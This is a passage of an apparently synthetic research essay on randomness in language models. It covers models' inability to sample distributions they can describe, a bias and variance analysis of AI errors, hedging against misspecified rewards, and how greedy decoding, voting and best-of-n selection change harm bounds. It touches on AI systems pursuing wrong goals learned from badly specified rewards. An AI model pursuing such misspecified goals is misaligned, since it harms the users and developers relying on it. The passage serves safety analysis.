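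The loss of entropy can also make a model's probabilities less informative. Jin and colleagues found that training made their model more confident in both right and wrong answers and narrowed the difference in confidence between them. A probability of 95% after such training may therefore reflect repeated reinforcement more than good evidence. The training could raise the probability even if the range of plausible rewards had not narrowed and information had not become easier to acquire.

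### Randomizing on request

A model could still hedge if it could follow a mixed strategy when one was useful. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested this in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, mainly with the older model GPT-4o. They asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100 and got 42 in 78% of 200 calls. When they ruled out 42, the model gave 37 in 52% of calls. When they asked for a coin flip, it answered heads 85% of the time. When they asked for A with 70% probability and B with 30%, it answered A every time.

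A higher temperature can't fix this. In some tests, the favoured answer's logit was 14 higher than the runner-up's. Turning that gap into a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17 (from $14/T = \log(70/30)$), but the highest available setting was 2.

Yet the same model could describe the distribution it failed to produce. When Jang and colleagues asked for the probabilities, or for a list of sample answers in one call, the total variation distance from the target averaged 0.03. When they asked for one sample per call, the distance was at least 0.43, even with step-by-step instructions for drawing at random. Those instructions don't help because they require a random number, which the model can't generate. In *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), a Llama model asked to return 1 with 75% probability proposed flipping a fair coin three times, despite a prompt stating that it had no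 random number generator.

Later training seems to be largely responsible. In three model families, the versions trained to follow instructions were further from the target distributions than the versions trained only to predict text. For the OLMo-2 model, the average distance rose from 0.236 to 0.442 over three further stages of training. Newer models give uneven results. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) asked for random whole numbers between −10 and 10, and Kimi-K2.5's answers were close to uniform in English but were all the same number in Chinese.

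This matters for hedging because a failed mixture can be worse than no mixture. In the earlier example with prizes of 100 for green and 60 for yellow, the best hedge bets on yellow 62.5% of the time and guarantees an expected payoff of 37.5. A model that calculated this mixture correctly but always gave the more probable answer would always bet on yellow, which guarantees only 18. Always betting on green, with no attempt to hedge, would guarantee 30. The developer can avoid the problem by having the model output the probabilities and using a random number generator to make the draw.

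Models strongly prefer known odds to unknown ones. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) had them choose between a known even chance and an urn with unknown proportions, and most chose the known option nearly every time, far more often than people do. But this is a fixed choice, and the test didn't offer a coin flip as a hedge. The models' training data presumably also includes many discussions of Ellsberg's urns, so they may be repeating the usual answer.

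### Inconsistent and systematic errors

If a model's randomness came from limited computation, its mistakes should vary from one attempt to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They had models answer each question at least 30 times and split the error into bias, the error of the average answer, and variance, the scatter around that average. They call the share of error due to variance error-incoherence.

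On a question with three options, one model might give the right answer 70% of the time and the two wrong answers 20% and 10% of the time. If error is measured by squared differences, its squared bias is 0.14 and its variance is 0.46, so 77% of its error is inconsistent. Another model might give the right answer 10% of the time and the same wrong answer 90% of the time. Its squared bias is 1.62 and its variance is 0.18, so only 10% of its error is inconsistent.

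Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from inconsistency. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones. Some of the measured inconsistency comes from the prompts, because each attempt on the multiple-choice tests included different worked examples.

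Harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning, so this pattern doesn't show that reasoning causes inconsistency. But even on the same question, longer attempts were more inconsistent than shorter ones, with similar accuracy. Raising the reasoning budget, by contrast, slightly reduced inconsistency in every model except Sonnet 4. The budget result is the closest of these to a test of making information easier to acquire, and it suggests that limited computation causes part of the variation, though perhaps not much.

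Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their tasks had clear right answers, so the models had little opportunity to learn a wrong goal from a badly specified reward. They acknowledge that if the training objective is itself wrong, systematic error could come to dominate as models improve.

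### Intervening on one policy

Two agents can choose with the same frequencies for different reasons, and an experiment that changes their circumstances can reveal those reasons. For example, the mechanic and another agent both make the right repair 88.1% of the time and the wrong one 11.9%. The mechanic does so because each unit of information lowers its net payoff by 0.5. The other agent knows which part is faulty and thinks without effort, but it fears that an adversary will tamper with its payoffs, within the limit that corresponds to an even base policy and $\beta = 2$.

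The table considers one change at a time. "Guarantee" means the lowest expected payoff under the original limit on tampering, unless the row says otherwise, and excludes what the mechanic spends on tests.

| Change | Hedging agent | Inattentive mechanic | Protection lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent must always take the action that it considers most likely to be right | Makes the right repair every time | Carries on as before, with 88.1% right | The hedger's guarantee falls from 0.717 to 0.653. The mechanic loses nothing |
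| Information costs half as much | Carries on as before | Learns more and makes the right repair 98.2% of the time | The mechanic's guarantee falls from 0.717 to 0.680. The hedger loses nothing |
| The adversary can change payoffs by only half as much | Makes the right repair 98.2% of the time | Carries on as before | None that is still needed: the hedger's guarantee under the new limit is 0.831 |
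| The adversary sees each choice before tampering | Stops randomizing | Carries on as before | The hedger's guarantee falls from 0.717 to 0.653, and the mechanic's to 0.534 |

The result in the first row depends on how the mechanic is derandomized. If the mechanic keeps running tests and always acts on the result, nothing changes, because it was already doing this. If someone looks only at the record of repairs and orders the mechanic to make the same repair every time, the test results go unused and accuracy drops from 88.1% to 50%.

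The second row shows how protection can disappear without anyone deciding to give it up. The mechanic's varied repairs happened to guard against tampering. When tests of the machine become easier, the mechanic becomes more accurate, so the repairs vary less and that protection shrinks. A hedging agent would change its policy only in response to information about the tampering, not because the tests became easier.

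Some changes don't separate the two agents. If all payoffs double while the price of information and the limit on tampering stay the same, both make the right repair 98.2% of the time. Some policies don't respond to any of these changes. The vending machine with a loose spring dispenses coffee 57.4% of the time, whatever the price of information and however certain its owner is about the value of tea. Much of a language model's randomness is probably of this kind. Its next-word probabilities don't become more concentrated just because the developer learns that the reward model was accurate.

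Such experiments would be harder to interpret on a real model. Telling a model that its instructions are definitely correct also changes the prompt, which can shift the answers for unrelated reasons. More reasoning can improve a calculation and clarify what the user wants at the same time, so a developer would need to vary the difficulty of the calculation and the clarity of the goal separately.

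### Greedy decoding, voting and picking the best of several

Developers already control randomness whenever they decide how to turn a model's probabilities into a single answer. Greedy decoding exaggerates small preferences. *Heads or Tails* (2025) points out that if a model gives heads a probability of 51%, it will say heads every time. Greedy decoding likewise eliminates a harmful answer with a probability of 1% if a harmless answer is the most probable one, but it always produces a harmful answer with a probability of 60%.

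Greedy decoding also does not always find the most probable answer, because it chooses one token at a time. Suppose a model starts 60% of its attempts with one opening and 40% with another. The first opening leads equally often to answers A, B and C, and the second always leads to D. Greedy decoding takes the more common opening and ends with an answer that has a probability of only 20%, although D has 40%.

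Majority voting avoids this by sampling many complete answers and returning the most common one, which here would usually be D. With enough votes, it always returns the model's most frequent answer, so it removes variance but not bias. When Hägele and colleagues averaged the answers of several o4-mini samples, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of samples and bias stayed the same. On a yes-or-no question, a vote among 25 independent samples is right 85% of the time if the model gets the question right 60% of the time, but only 15% of the time if the model gets it right 40% of the time.

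In best-of-several selection, a reward model or a program scores several samples and keeps the highest-scoring one. The method needs randomness because identical samples leave nothing to choose from. Jin and colleagues found that models with more entropy tended to do better on mathematics when only one of 64 attempts had to be right, but the relationship was weak on some tests and slightly negative for programming.

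Each method's effect depends on why the samples vary. The next table shows the effects for the hedge between green and yellow and for the mechanic. It assumes that each of the mechanic's attempts includes a fresh test and, in the last row, that the mechanic can tell whether a repair worked.

| Method | Hedge: share of bets on green | Hedge: guaranteed expected payoff | Mechanic: right repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
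| One draw | 37.5% | 37.5 | 88.1% |
| Always the most probable action | 0% | 18 | 88.1%, acting on the test |
| Majority of three | 31.6% | 34.5 | 96.1% |
| Best of four by size of prize | 84.7% | 31.8 | not applicable |
| Best of four by checking the result | not applicable | not applicable | 99.98% |

Voting improves the mechanic's accuracy because it pools three test results, but it weakens the hedge because the three draws contain no information to pool and the vote moves the policy away from the proportions that made it safe. Choosing the best of four by prize size also weakens the hedge because it assumes that the estimated value of each bet is reliable.

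Voting improves accuracy but requires three tests, which cost 0.492 at the original price. That leaves the mechanic with a net value of 0.469, less than the 0.5 from guessing. Voting is worthwhile only if mistakes are worse for the user than the mechanic assumed, or if extra tests are cheap. It gains nothing if the three votes rely on the same test result, as when a model reasons once and then samples three final answers from that reasoning. Hägele and colleagues add that voting is often impractical for agents that act in the world, because they can't undo one attempt before making the next.

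Best-of-several selection still limits harm. An action can win only if it appears among the $n$ samples, so its probability rises by at most a factor of $n$. The best of 100 samples therefore satisfies the same limit as a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$. In the purchasing example, choosing the best of 100 samples picks the fraud about once in 10,000 purchases, and choosing the best of a million picks it 63% of the time. A developer who draws more samples to improve quality loosens the limit in proportion, even though the model hasn't changed.

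### Does the source matter if the probabilities are the same?

The hedging agent and the inattentive mechanic have identical choice probabilities only at one price of information and one limit on tampering, so it is still useful to distinguish them. An observer could tell them apart by changing the price of information or the range of plausible rewards. Fudenberg and colleagues' proof that choices can't separate caution from effort doesn't rule this out, because it covers only choices from different menus. If two agents did respond identically to every such change, there would be no practical reason to distinguish them.

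A developer might reply that the explanation for the randomness is still irrelevant, because safety depends only on the bound. Much of this is right, since the proofs that limit reward loss and harm use only the probabilities. A developer approving one fixed policy for one fixed use can compute the bound and ignore where the randomness came from. Requiring the randomness to be intended as protection could even make things worse, if it led the developer to reject an accidentally random policy with a better bound.

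But companies often retrain AI systems, give them better tools, let them reason for longer and change how they sample. Each change can alter the probabilities, and a bound for the old policy doesn't carry over to the new one. If the developer could recompute the bound after every change, the source of the randomness would matter little. That is feasible when there are two possible repairs, but for a model that writes whole documents, estimating the probability of rare actions takes a lot of computation. Developers therefore need to know which changes are likely to move the bound. If the randomness comes from limited reasoning, they need a new estimate when they let the model reason for longer. If it comes from a KL penalty, a better reward model could justify a weaker penalty, but this has no effect until the developer retrains the model. If it comes only from the sampling temperature, changing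 that one setting can remove it.
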